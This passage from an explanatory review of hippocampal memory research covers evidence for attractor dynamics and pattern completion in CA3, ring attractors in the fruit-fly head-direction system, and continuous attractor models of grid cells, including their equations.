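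A mouse's place cell can acquire a new place field after one run along a track, which repeated pairing of spikes cannot easily explain. Li and Roxin (2023), in *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model with behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity*, describe the mechanism that researchers found in CA1. A dendrite, one of the branches that receive a cell's inputs, produces a plateau potential, a large and long-lasting rise in voltage. CA3 inputs that were active within a few seconds of the plateau then become effective, even if they had no effect before. Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity. Unlike in Hebbian learning, the strengthened inputs need not have helped the cell to fire, and the time window for strengthening lasts for seconds, long enough to cover a stretch of the animal's path. Li and Roxin reduced the rule to a simple formula for the change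 in a synapse after one trial, and used a time-symmetric version to store many spatial memories in a recurrent network.

Janelia's *New research suggests cellular process behind episodic memories* summarises a 2024 study in which Yiding Li, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found this kind of plasticity in CA3. They recorded the voltage inside CA3 cells of moving mice and used light to switch particular inputs on or off. The plasticity that created place fields occurred at the recurrent synapses between CA3 cells, not at the synapses from the dentate gyrus, and was symmetric in time, like the spike-pairing rule. CA3 needed input from the entorhinal cortex, but not from the dentate gyrus, to update its activity as the mouse moved. The team then built a model with this learning rule and an outside input that tracks movement. The model developed attractor dynamics while it was still learning, and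 it could store more memories than comparable networks, especially when the memories were similar.

This is the best evidence that experience writes patterns into the recurrent synapses of CA3. However, the team showed attractor dynamics only in the model, since they did not push CA3 off a stored pattern in a live mouse and watch it return. In a running animal, entorhinal input also keeps changing CA3 activity, so CA3 never settles without outside influence. According to The Scientist's *The Brain's Inner DJ Balances Electrical Activity to Build Memories*, Jayeeta Basu's group at New York University found that CA3 place cells depend on a combination of entorhinal signals to keep existing maps stable while taking in new information. Some of the stability that looks like an attractor may therefore come from entorhinal input.

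### Removing plasticity from CA3

In 2002 Kazu Nakazawa and colleagues bred mice whose CA3 pyramidal cells lacked the NMDA receptor, which many synapses need in order to strengthen. As Willshaw and colleagues explain, fast signalling between the cells still worked, so the mutation impaired learning at these synapses without silencing them. The mice learned to find a platform hidden underwater in a pool by using four cues around it, and the mutants did as well as normal mice when all the cues were present. After the experimenters removed three of the cues, normal mice still searched in the right place, but the mutants showed a much weaker preference for it. The mutants' place fields in CA1, which receives its main input from CA3, were also disrupted when most of the cues were missing.

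Damage to CA3 in rats has a similar effect. *A process analysis of the CA3 subregion of the hippocampus* describes a test in which rats had to remember a location on a "cheese board", a round table with holes, for a short time. A black curtain with four cues surrounded the table. Rats with CA3 lesions did steadily worse as the experimenters removed more cues.

These results fit pattern completion, since the animals fail only when the cue is partial, but they don't show where or when the failure occurs. The mutation was present throughout training, so the mice may have stored a poorer memory. *Assigning Function to Adult-Born Neurons* points out that recall is a behaviour, and pattern completion is only one of the processes that could produce it. The mutation also removed NMDA receptors from the synapses that entorhinal fibres make on CA3 cells. Plasticity at those synapses could link a cue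 directly to a stored pattern, so losing it might impair recall even if the recurrent synapses contributed nothing.

### From a square box to a round one

Other experiments look for attractors in the activity of place cells. When a rat goes from one room to a very different one, its place cells often switch to an unrelated arrangement of place fields, or map, and some fall silent while others begin to fire. This is called global remapping. In rate remapping, the cells keep their place fields and change only how strongly they fire. If each map is an attractor, then as one familiar place is gradually changed into another, the activity should stay on the first map for a while and then switch abruptly to the second.

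In 2005, Tom Wills and colleagues trained rats until their place cells had separate maps for a square box and a round one, then put the rats into a series of octagons between the two shapes. The cells switched abruptly and together from one map to the other. Lever, who worked on the study, considers it a classic demonstration of the ideas of Marr and Hopfield in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum* (2026). He also explains that the result depends heavily on training. Rats that were new to square and round boxes differing only in shape used much the same map for both, and separate maps developed over days or weeks. The recorded cells were in CA1, which has few recurrent connections of its own, so the experiment could not show where the switch began.

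In the same year, Jill Leutgeb and colleagues recorded from CA3 as well as CA1 while they changed a square enclosure into a circle through five intermediate shapes, keeping the distant landmarks in place. The activity changed gradually, with no switch. The same cells kept firing in the same places but at different rates, which is called rate remapping.

A one-line model shows how recurrent connections can produce either result. Let x be the state of the network, close to +1 when it matches the stored square pattern and close to −1 when it matches the circle. The outside input I falls from +1 to −1 in six equal steps as the box goes through its seven shapes. At each shape the state settles where

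x = tanh(I + wx)

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps x between −1 and +1, and w is the strength of the recurrent connections. With no recurrence (w = 0), the first change of shape lowers x from 0.76 to 0.58. With w = 0.5, it lowers x from 0.90 to 0.79, so the network stays closer to the stored pattern, but x still falls smoothly to 0 at the middle shape. The network can have two stable states for the same input only when w is greater than 1. With w = 1.5, x is still 0.86 at the middle shape, then jumps to −0.94 at the next. When the shapes are shown in reverse order, the network likewise stays in the circle state through the middle shape. This dependence on the order of the shapes is called hysteresis.

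A gradual change therefore does not rule out useful recurrent connections, though in this simple model it does rule out two stable states. Rennó-Costa, Lisman and Verschure (2014), in *A Signature of Attractor Dynamics in the CA3 Region of the Hippocampus*, argue that an attractor network should produce Leutgeb's results while strong input keeps arriving. They simulated 10,000 CA3 cells, 800,000 dentate cells and 160,000 entorhinal cells. In each cycle of a fast rhythm, the CA3 cells with the strongest input fire first, and inhibition shuts the network down about 3.3 milliseconds later. Recurrent excitation takes 1 millisecond to arrive, so it has just enough time to act. It can make a cell in the stored pattern fire when outside input alone is too weak, but it cannot undo spikes that strong outside input has already caused in cells outside the pattern. Activity therefore moves towards the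 stored pattern without reaching it, and the number of spikes from cells outside the pattern grows as the box changes.

The model also reproduced a difference between the dentate gyrus and CA3 in the recordings by Leutgeb's group. When the shape of the box changed by one step from the square or the circle, activity changed much more in the dentate gyrus than in CA3, although the dentate gyrus feeds CA3 directly. When the shape changed a lot, activity in both areas changed by about the same amount. Rennó-Costa and colleagues could not match this pattern without recurrent connections. Adding them raised the correlation between CA3 activity in two shapes by 0.35 when the shapes were neighbours and by 0.20 when they were far apart, as expected if each stored shape had a basin of attraction.

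Leutgeb's group also saw hysteresis in CA3 but not in the dentate gyrus. Rennó-Costa and colleagues attribute it to learning, because their simulated CA3 showed a similar effect if its recurrent synapses kept changing during the sessions. There is some support for this in the data. When rats returned to the square box after visiting the intermediate shapes, the correlation with their earlier activity there was about 0.90. Without visits to other shapes in between, it was 0.93 in one study and 0.96 in another.

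Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from it. First, Rennó-Costa and colleagues chose the strength of the recurrent connections that best fit these same recordings. Second, every cell starts each cycle of about 36 milliseconds at rest. The simulated CA3 completes a pattern within a few milliseconds but never holds it into the next cycle, so it lacks the persistence that Khona and Fiete require of an attractor.

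Abrupt switches are no easier to interpret, because a sudden change in CA3 or CA1 may be inherited from the entorhinal cortex. In 2010 Laura Colgin and colleagues compared rats that had learned the two box shapes in one location with rats that had learned them in different locations. As the box was morphed, hippocampal activity changed gradually in the first group and sharply in the second. In the second group, the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex also changed their alignment. When Rennó-Costa and colleagues realigned their simulated grid cells halfway through the morph, the simulated CA3 switched abruptly too.

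### Changing rooms in an instant

Karel Jezek and colleagues (2011) let rats learn two boxes that differed in their lights, then abruptly swapped one set of lights for the other while the rat was inside, a procedure often called teleportation. The CA3 cells flickered between the map of the old box and the map of the new one before settling on the new one, rather than passing gradually through a blend of the two. The whole set of active cells often changed from one cycle of the theta rhythm to the next, and a cycle lasts only about an eighth of a second. The two maps were also better separated near the end of a cycle than near its beginning, as they would be if the network began each cycle with a mixed input and then settled on one map.

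Flickering is hard to explain if CA3 simply averages its inputs, and it is among the best evidence for competing discrete states. But a state that can vanish after an eighth of a second is less stable than the simple picture of a ball in a valley suggests. Recordings from CA3 alone also cannot rule out that the entorhinal input alternated between two versions of the scene and CA3 followed it.

### Landmarks in conflict

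The most direct way to test whether CA3 completes a pattern or inherits it from its inputs is to record both those inputs and CA3's output. Neunuebel and Knierim (2014), in *CA3 retrieves coherent representations from degraded input*, did this with rats running around a circular track. The track had four sections with different textures, and a curtain around the room carried six large landmarks. Once the rats knew the arrangement well, the experimenters rotated the track and the landmarks in opposite directions, putting them out of alignment by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees.

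Knierim and Neunuebel (2016), in *Tracking the flow of hippocampal computation*, describe how each area responded:

| Area | Response when track and landmarks disagreed |
|---|---|
| Medial entorhinal cortex | Followed the landmarks on the curtain, with a correlation to normal activity that fell as the conflict grew |
| Lateral entorhinal cortex | Weak signal at every angle, which followed the track |
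| Dentate gyrus | Similar to normal at 45 degrees, almost unrelated at the larger angles |
| CA3 | Clear, coherent map at every angle, which followed the track |
| CA1 | Split, with some place fields following the track and about as many following the landmarks |

The only recorded signals about the track came from areas whose activity barely resembled its normal pattern, yet CA3 still produced a coherent map. Knierim and Neunuebel interpret this as pattern completion. By contrast, CA1 also receives entorhinal input but has few recurrent connections, and its map lost coherence.

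They place the result on a graph of how much the output changes as the input changes. If CA3 is an attractor network, the curve should be S-shaped, with small input changes causing even smaller output changes (completion) and large input changes causing even larger ones (separation). Their experiment covered only the first part of the curve, so they rely on results from other laboratories for the rest. When rats explored two completely different rooms, their CA3 maps were unrelated, while their CA1 maps kept some similarity. Another group identified active cells by genes that switch on briefly after a cell fires. CA3 activity changed less than CA1 activity when the experimenters altered a few cues in a room, and more when they moved the rat to a new room.

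There are several reasons to be cautious about Neunuebel and Knierim's results. They did not record the septum, the brainstem and other areas that also send input to CA3. Their task does not test memory, so the activity cannot be matched with successful or failed recall. Their dentate recordings may also mix cell types. *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons* notes that earlier recordings from this area probably included cells other than the ones that send its output to CA3. The same paper found that single CA3 cells in slices made similar input patterns less alike, although a whole population of such cells could still complete patterns.

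Correlations may also understate the signal that CA3 receives from the lateral entorhinal cortex. Rennó-Costa and colleagues estimate that a CA3 cell receives about 1,500 inputs from this area. If each carries a faint signal about the track, their sum can carry a strong one, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of inputs while independent noise grows only with its square root. Some of the clean-up could therefore happen in a single feedforward step. Such a step would not easily explain why CA3 did not follow the strong landmark signal from the medial entorhinal cortex, whereas competition within a recurrent network would.

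### The two ends of CA3

Recurrent connections in CA3 become denser from the proximal end, next to the dentate gyrus, to the distal end. If these connections cause pattern completion, the distal end should complete patterns more than the proximal end. In the track experiment, distal and intermediate CA3 kept a coherent map, as predicted, while proximal CA3 changed as much as the dentate gyrus and appeared to separate patterns.

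Zheng and colleagues found that mossy fibre input also increased towards the distal end of the block of mouse CA3 they mapped. Most thorny cells had around 50 mossy inputs. About 2% had more than 100, with a maximum close to 300, and these cells were concentrated at the distal end. Proximal and distal CA3 may therefore differ because of their dentate input as well as their recurrent connections.

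Researchers have to interfere with the recurrent connections to separate such causes. Kong, Zabeh and colleagues, in *Recurrent Connectivity Shapes Spatial Coding in Hippocampal CA3 Subregions*, imaged both ends of CA3 in active animals and then genetically disrupted the release of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, in part of the area. In distal CA3, this made the cells worse at distinguishing contexts. Artificial networks with different amounts of recurrence reproduced the differences between the two ends of CA3.

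The result supports a causal role for local excitation but does not settle what that excitation does. Before the manipulation, distal cells had activity that was specific to each context and changed over time, while proximal cells had stable activity that generalised across contexts. The distal activity fits an attractor network that keeps a separate map for each place, which would resist a small conflict within one place and still distinguish between two places. The proximal activity is harder to reconcile with the track experiment, in which proximal cells were the ones that separated similar situations. Kong and colleagues tested whether cells' activity differed between contexts, so their experiment does not show that distal CA3 rebuilds a pattern from part of a cue.

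### Completion by another route

In *Neural computation in the mammalian hippocampus*, Kunze and Treves (2024) still put autoassociation in CA3 at the core of the theory Marr inspired. They also warn that new findings cast doubt on some of the theory's idealised assumptions, and that the theory rests almost entirely on laboratory data.

The hippocampus may not even need a recurrent CA3 to complete patterns. Each set of connections from one area to the next is a heteroassociative memory, and a chain of these can clean up a cue without feedback within any area. In *Memory Storage Fidelity in the Hippocampal Circuit*, Neher, Cheng and Wiskott (2015) simulated a hippocampus with one hundredth as many cells as a rat's. They stored 252 patterns in it and recalled them from noisy cues, with the CA3 recurrent connections switched on or off.

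Neher and colleagues first rebuilt an earlier model by Rolls and found that switching off the recurrent connections in CA3 abolished completion there but did not harm the final output in the entorhinal cortex. In their own model, when the stored patterns were random, the recurrent connections improved recall within CA3. They improved the final output only when the cue was badly damaged, and with such cues they also made the network more likely to return the wrong memory. With more realistic patterns based on grid cells, they made the final output worse at every level of noise. Neher and colleagues conclude that a simpler route, from the entorhinal cortex to CA1 and back, is enough to store memories.

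Their grid-cell patterns came from 252 locations in a single box one metre across, where neighbouring locations produce similar activity. Hopfield's simulations had already shown that an autoassociative network confuses similar memories, and overlapping locations like these suit a continuous attractor better than separate point attractors. Behavioural-timescale plasticity may also help, because in the 2024 model it worked well with similar memories. The animal experiments also count against the simpler route, because mice without NMDA receptors in CA3 failed when most of the cues were gone, even though their entorhinal connections to CA1 were intact. This route is evidently not enough on its own in mice that have learned with an impaired CA3.

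### CA3 as a generator of sequences

William Levy proposed another rival account in 1996, in which CA3 learns the order of events and uses it to predict what comes next. Place cells do fire in order as an animal moves, and during rest the hippocampus often replays the same order faster. *Recurrent synapses and circuits in the CA3 region of the hippocampus* illustrates replay with 13 place cells that fire in sequence along a path and later fire again in the same order or in reverse.

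A sequence generator should have stronger connections from each cell to the ones that fire after it than in the reverse direction. One possible sign of this is that place fields move backwards along a track with experience, as later cells begin to receive excitation from earlier ones. During the first session with conflicting landmarks, CA3 fields moved backwards while CA1 fields did not seem to move on average. Inah Lee, James Knierim and colleagues first took this as evidence of fast learning in CA3. *Functional Differences in the Backward Shifts of CA1 and CA3 Place Fields* explains why they changed their minds. Individual CA1 fields had moved, but about half went forwards and half backwards, so the movements cancelled out. Lee and Knierim concluded that individual CA1 fields followed different cues, while recurrent connections made the CA3 fields respond together. The difference between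 the two areas therefore supported pattern completion more than sequence learning.

The symmetric plasticity of CA3 synapses strengthens connections in both directions, which also counts against a purely forward sequence store but fits replay in both directions rather well. An attractor network can produce sequences too, if something such as fatigue pushes the activity out of each state after it has formed. Sammons and colleagues modelled a simpler sequence of this sort within sharp waves, the bursts of CA3 activity that accompany replay. Athorny cells fire first and excite inhibitory neurons, which hold back the thorny cells. As fatigue reduces the athorny cells' firing, the thorny cells take over, and their activity peaks an average of 29 milliseconds after that of the athorny cells. The model describes the order in which two kinds of cell become active, not the order of remembered events.

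### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for experiments that change CA3 directly during recall. Knierim and Neunuebel suggest using light to weaken the entorhinal and dentate inputs separately, to see whether this shifts CA3 between pattern completion and pattern separation. A stricter test would leave learning untouched and block only the synapses between CA3 cells, just as the animal receives a partial cue. If memory and the CA3 pattern both survived, the feedforward connections would be responsible for recall.

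Researchers could also use light to activate part of a stored group of CA3 cells while the animal sits still and its other inputs stay constant. If CA3 is an attractor network, the rest of the group should join in, the pattern should outlast the light, and a few cells silenced briefly should start firing again. If CA3 generates sequences, activity should move on to the cells that normally fire next. If CA3 only passes on its inputs, activity should end with the light and spread no further than chance connections would carry it. Noise and steady entorhinal input would make these outcomes harder to tell apart, and a memory that lasts for one theta cycle at a time might look much like a brief feedforward response. Researchers would therefore need to record many cells of the group at once, with a resolution of a few milliseconds.

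## How do continuous attractors track direction and position?

An animal can face any direction, so a network that stores the animal's heading needs a stable state for every angle. Separate point attractors, like those of a Hopfield network, would pull each heading towards the nearest stored one. Theorists avoid this by making the strength of each connection depend only on the difference between the headings that its two neurons signal. The connections then have the same pattern around every heading, so if one heading is stable, all of them are.

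In 1990 James Taube, Robert Muller and James Ranck described head-direction cells in rats. Each cell fires when the head points in one particular direction, wherever the animal is, and the cells keep working in darkness.

### A ring that holds a heading

The standard model arranges N neurons in a circle, ordered by their preferred heading θ. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write it as one equation:

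τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [ J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k) ] φ(h_k) + c

Here h_j is the total input to neuron j. Its firing rate φ(h_j) is h_j when h_j is positive and zero otherwise. The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron responds, c is a constant drive that every neuron receives, and v is proportional to how fast the animal is turning. J_I is negative, so every neuron inhibits all the others. The J_E term adds excitation between neurons with similar headings and further inhibition between neurons with opposite ones.

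Suppose the animal is still, so that v = 0, and all the neurons fire equally. If activity rises slightly around one heading, the connections feed this excess back at J_E/2 times its size. When J_E is greater than 2, the excess grows faster than it decays. The broad inhibition then silences the neurons furthest from that heading, which weakens the feedback until growth and decay balance, leaving a bump of activity. In a large ring with J_E = 4, the bump covers exactly half the circle.

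The same bump centred on any other heading is just as stable. In the energy picture, the valley has become a circular trench with a flat floor, so a sideways push can move the bump to another heading.

Turning supplies that sideways push. If the bump is centred on ψ, its neurons together send neuron j an input proportional to

J_E cos(θ_j − ψ) + v sin(θ_j − ψ)

The sine term is positive on one side of the bump and negative on the other, so activity rises ahead of the bump and falls behind it. Solving the full equation for a large ring gives the bump's speed:

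dψ/dt = v / (τ J_E)

Because the bump moves at a speed proportional to the turning signal, its position is a running total of the animal's turns. This process, path integration for heading, needs no landmarks, but without them past errors stay in the total.

Real synapses are unlikely to change strength with every turn, as the v term requires, but two extra rings of neurons can produce the same effect. Neurons in one side ring receive the current heading from the main ring, fire more during clockwise turns, and send their output back to positions slightly clockwise of where their input came from. Neurons in the other side ring fire more during anticlockwise turns and shift their output anticlockwise. When the animal is still, the effects of the two side rings cancel. William Skaggs and colleagues proposed an arrangement of this kind in 1995.

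### The compass in the fly brain

Twenty years later, experimenters found a literal version of the model in the fruit fly. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a ball floating on air, surrounded by a screen that turned as the fly turned. They imaged neurons whose branches each fill one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the brain, using a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active.

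In all 15 flies that saw a single bright stripe, the neurons showed one bump of activity, about 82 degrees wide, which moved around the ring as the fly turned. Scenes with many features or two identical stripes also produced a single bump of about the same width, so the ring does not simply copy the visual field. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, but its error grew over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the network held the heading, sometimes for more than 30 seconds.

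These recordings could not rule out that the ellipsoid body displays a heading computed somewhere else. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by using light to excite a few of the same neurons, now called compass neurons, in tethered flies as they beat their wings. The light created an artificial bump of activity, and as it grew, the natural one faded and disappeared. After the light went off, the artificial bump settled at a normal level of activity and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. When the experimenters excited two places at once, they could always suppress one bump by stimulating the other strongly enough.

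The bump drifted gradually through neighbouring positions, as a ring attractor predicts. If the neurons simply competed until one group won, the bump would sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Kim and colleagues also measured the light needed to make the bump jump to a new place, and found no significant difference between jumps of 90 and 180 degrees. This fits narrow excitation combined with equal inhibition everywhere else. A null result from a small experiment is weak evidence by itself, but the strength of the input needed for a jump also matched this version of the model.

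Kim and colleagues showed that the network holds a heading, but not that it adds up turns, because the bump seldom followed the fly's turning during tethered flight in darkness. They suspect that the tether deprived the flies of normal signals from the halteres, which sense rotation. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) provides evidence that the network does add up turns. It describes separate neurons in walking flies that shift the heading signal clockwise and anticlockwise. The heading system needs these neurons to track turns in the dark, and stimulating them moves the heading signal in the predicted direction. They receive input from the compass neurons and project back to them, as the two side rings do in the model.

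Vivek Jayaraman, whose laboratory ran the light experiments, told the Simons Foundation that this was the clearest example of a neural ring attractor (*In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, 2017). The design varies between species. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb simulated the fly and locust circuits in *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly's pattern of inhibition lets its bump respond faster to turns, and extra recurrent connections make the locust's bump more resistant to noise.

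### How few neurons are enough

Theorists long assumed that a perfectly flat trench needs infinitely many neurons. With only a few neurons, the trench floor has dips at most connection strengths. When the animal stops, the bump slides into the nearest dip, and small turning signals then fail to move it. The fly's compass has far fewer distinct headings than theorists thought an accurate ring needed.

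Noorman and colleagues nevertheless found little sign of such dips. They compared the bump's position before and after flies paused while walking in the dark. The differences clustered around zero, and the bump did not favour particular angles. In several flies, the bump also moved at a consistent speed wherever it was on the ring.

Their mathematics explains how a small network could do this. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 values of J_E at which the floor is exactly flat. For six neurons these are 12, 4 and 2.4, and the middle one is easy to check by hand. Suppose three neurons are active, at −60, 0 and 60 degrees. Moving the bump slightly changes each neuron's input in proportion to the sine of its angle. The connections return that change multiplied by J_E/6 times the sum of the squared sines. That sum is 1.5, so at J_E = 4 the multiplier is exactly 1 and the network sustains the moved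 bump. With a smaller multiplier the bump would slide back, and with a larger one it would keep moving.

Small networks can be this accurate, but they are more sensitive than large ones to noise and to errors in J_E. The theory does not explain what keeps a fly's synapses so close to a special value.

### Head-direction cells in sleeping rodents

The rodent compass is spread over several brain areas, and nobody has a wiring diagram of it to compare with the model, so experimenters have looked at what its cells do when the outside world has little influence. In 2015, Adrien Peyrache, György Buzsáki and colleagues recorded head-direction cells in the thalamus and the postsubiculum, a cortical area near the hippocampus, in awake and sleeping mice. Cells with similar preferred headings still fired together during sleep, so their joint activity still formed a bump. The bump drifted about as fast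 in REM sleep as in waking, and about ten times faster in slow-wave sleep.

In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues analysed recordings of head-direction cells without using any information about where the head was pointing. The cells' joint activity traced out a ring, which was the same in waking and REM sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) also reports a ring of head-direction activity in slow-wave sleep.

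Head-direction cells stay coordinated while a mouse sleeps, and this can't be explained by head movements. Internal connections are the natural explanation, although the recordings do not show which area contains them. The bump of activity also moves quickly around the ring during sleep, which is poor evidence that the circuit could hold one heading still.

### From a ring to a sheet

Position on a floor has two dimensions, so the model needs a sheet of neurons. A sheet with repeated bumps can produce the lattice of firing places that grid cells show. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, gave every neuron a uniform excitatory drive and made it inhibit a ring of neurons around it. If the inhibition is strong enough, even activity becomes unstable and breaks up into blobs, which settle into a triangular lattice. Their equations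 are

τ ds_i/dt = −s_i + f( Σ_j W_ij s_j + B_i )

W_ij = W₀( x_i − x_j − l e_j )

B_i = A ( 1 + α e_i · **v** )

Here s_i is the activity of neuron i, x_i is its position on the sheet, and f sets negative inputs to zero. W₀ describes the ring of inhibition. Each neuron has a direction label e_i (north, south, east or west), and its outgoing inhibition is centred a small distance l from it in that direction. The input B_i combines a constant drive A with a term that grows when the animal's velocity **v** points in the neuron's direction, and α sets the size of that effect. When the rat runs east, the east-labelled neurons become more active and the lattice flows across the sheet. A neuron fires each time a blob passes over it, so the places on the floor where it fires form a triangular grid.

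Sliding the lattice from one blob to the next gives the same pattern. All the network's different states therefore fit into one rhombus-shaped tile, where leaving by one edge means re-entering by the opposite edge. Joining one pair of opposite edges makes a tube. Joining the tube's ends makes a torus, or ring doughnut shape, and the network's activity lies on this torus.

A grid module is a group of grid cells with the same spacing and orientation. When a rat moves by one full grid spacing, the module's activity repeats, so activity in one module cannot distinguish the two places. The combined activity of modules with different spacings can. Along a line, a module that repeats every 40 cm and another that repeats every 60 cm return to the same joint state only after 120 cm.

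To test accuracy, Burak and Fiete fed the recorded movements of a real rat into a simulated sheet of 128 × 128 neurons whose opposite edges were connected. After 20 minutes and about 260 metres, the network's estimate of position was off by less than 15 cm, compared with a grid spacing of about 48 cm. A sheet of 40 × 40 neurons also produced clear grids. Only the connections between neurons matter in these simulations, so neurons that are neighbours on the sheet need not be physically close in the brain. The model is therefore compatible with the finding that adjacent grid cells in the brain often fire in different places.

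### Many maps in one network

Place cells raise a different problem, since most of them have unrelated firing places in different rooms. In 1997 Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton proposed that one hippocampal network stores many two-dimensional maps, which they called charts. Every cell has a position on each chart, chosen independently. The connection between two cells is the sum of contributions from all the charts, each larger the closer the two cells are on that chart:

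J_ij = Σ_c G( distance between i and j on chart c )

A bump on the chart for room A consists of cells that are neighbours on that chart. The same cells are scattered at random on the chart for room B, so the connections stored for room B spread their excitation thinly and act as background noise. This is the same crosstalk as in a Hopfield network, but between whole maps instead of single patterns, and with too many charts the noise would eventually overwhelm the bump. When the animal enters another room, the bump moves to another chart, which experimenters observe as global remapping. The symmetric plasticity at CA3 synapses suits this scheme, because cells with neighbouring place fields fire close together in time whichever way the animal runs.

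Charts can also hold separate memories of different events in the same room. In *Place Cell Rate Remapping by CA3 Recurrent Collaterals*, Solstad, Yousif and Sejnowski (2014) built a CA3 model with 18 cells for each of 225 positions. Connections depended on the distance between two cells' places and on how strongly the cells fired in each of two contexts, a square box and a round one. They then changed the outside input from one context to the other in six steps, as in the experiments that changed a box's shape.

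When two-thirds of the cells at each position belonged to both memories, the average activity changed gradually, as Jill Leutgeb's group had found in rats, but many individual cells switched abruptly at different steps. When the two memories shared no cells, the whole population switched together. The network with shared cells could still recover memories. Given a random context signal, its output had a correlation of 0.66 with one of the stored contexts, compared with 0.38 for the input. A gradual change in the average can therefore come from many local attractors switching at different moments, which the one-line model of the box experiments could not represent. However, as Solstad and colleagues strengthened the recurrent connections, the bump could rest at fewer positions when the spatial input was removed.

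Learning could produce similar maps without hand-chosen weights. In *When and Where*, Yu, Wang and Balasubramanian (2026) trained a recurrent network of 512 units, modelling CA3, to fill in missing parts of its sensory input. When the input depended on location, the units developed stable place fields. When the input was two signals separated by a delay, the units fired one after another during the delay. Mixing the two kinds of input shifted the units smoothly between these behaviours, so the same circuit might support a map or a sequence, depending on what the animal is doing.

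### What recordings from grid cells show

In an attractor sheet, each grid cell can change where it fires, but two cells in the same module must keep the same offset from each other. Yoon, Buice and colleagues (2013), in *Specific evidence of low-dimensional continuous attractor dynamics in grid cells*, tested this with 223 pairs of rat grid cells recorded together. The cells in each pair had almost identical grid spacings and orientations. In 84 pairs recorded again more than an hour later, any change in the offset was within measurement error, although the individual cells' grids had shifted detectably.

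The offsets also persisted through larger changes. When experimenters resized a familiar box, the grids of single cells stretched or shrank, but the offsets in seven recorded pairs stayed fixed. In 24 pairs recorded in new rooms, the grids expanded at first and then shrank over about a week, but the offsets stayed the same, even on the first visit, while hippocampal place cells were forming a new map. Yoon and colleagues conclude that neither landmarks nor place cells set the offsets.

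They also tested whether the activity returns to its normal pattern after a disturbance. When they used only the spikes fired while a rat ran in one direction, such as north, the offsets differed slightly from their usual values, as if running had stretched the pattern. The difference faded within seconds when they used spikes from before or after the run, so the activity seems to relax back to normal. But this disturbance was natural and small, and the input that caused it faded at about the same speed, so the pattern may have recovered because of the circuit itself or only because the input faded.

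Comparing grid cells in pairs reveals only part of a torus's structure. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. At each moment, the firing rates of a module's cells define a point in a space with one dimension per cell. After reducing the data to six dimensions, the team drew a ball around every point and gradually increased the balls' radius. As the balls merge, holes appear and then fill in, and holes that last over a wide range of radii reflect the real shape of the data. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had exactly these features, which lasted longer than in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

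The floor of the box is flat, so the torus could not have come directly from the animal's surroundings. Gardner and colleagues then moved the rats to a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the cells' grids. The torus remained, and each cell kept nearly the same position on it. The average shift between the box and the track was 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees when the team shuffled the cells. The torus was also present in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module where it was missing had only 72 usable cells, and in another, it appeared when the team analysed only the cells that fire in bursts.

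More recent experiments have extended the result to learning and to navigation in the dark:

- *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* (2024) covers 747 grid cells from four animals in virtual reality. When the cells changed their firing places, correlations between them stayed the same, and the bump followed a new path on the same torus.
- *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* (2025) describes grid maps of a new environment that broke into pieces during learning. Different firing fields of a single cell even moved by different amounts, while correlations between cells remained stable.
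- *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) compares pairs of cells in 11 mice during ordinary foraging and during a task that required them to navigate in the dark. The strength of each pair's joint firing in one condition had a correlation of 0.89 with its strength in the other, although the cells switched between reference frames.

Grid-cell modules are coordinated but not rigidly locked together. *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated* (2022) reports that modules moved together even when darkness made their estimate of position drift from the rat's true position. *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping* found that, between two familiar rooms, each module shifted by a different amount on its own torus. The two findings are compatible if something coordinates the modules during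 a journey but lets each start from a different point in each room. The separate shifts could also explain why place cells remap, because they give place cells a new combination of inputs. Place cells remapped less completely when training had made the modules' shifts more alike.

### Why grids come in separate sizes

Grid spacing increases in steps from the top to the bottom of the medial entorhinal cortex, with each module's spacing about 1.4 to 1.7 times that of the one before. Many properties of the tissue vary smoothly along the same axis, so the steps need explaining. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) models a stack of attractor sheets in which the distance of inhibition increases gradually. Excitatory connections between neighbouring sheets pull them into the same spacing, until the mismatch grows large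 enough to make the spacing jump. In *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* (Urdapilleta, Si and Treves, 2017), cells form grids through fatigue, and connections between the cells group their spacings into modules.

*Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) proposes a more general mechanism called peak selection. The local interactions favour several particular spacings, which can be pictured as peaks at fixed positions. A smooth gradient in the tissue changes the peaks' heights, and the network adopts the spacing of the tallest one. The same peak stays tallest for some distance along the gradient, until another overtakes it and the spacing jumps. The boundaries between modules therefore form without a separate signal to mark them.

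### Noise, faulty weights and bent grids

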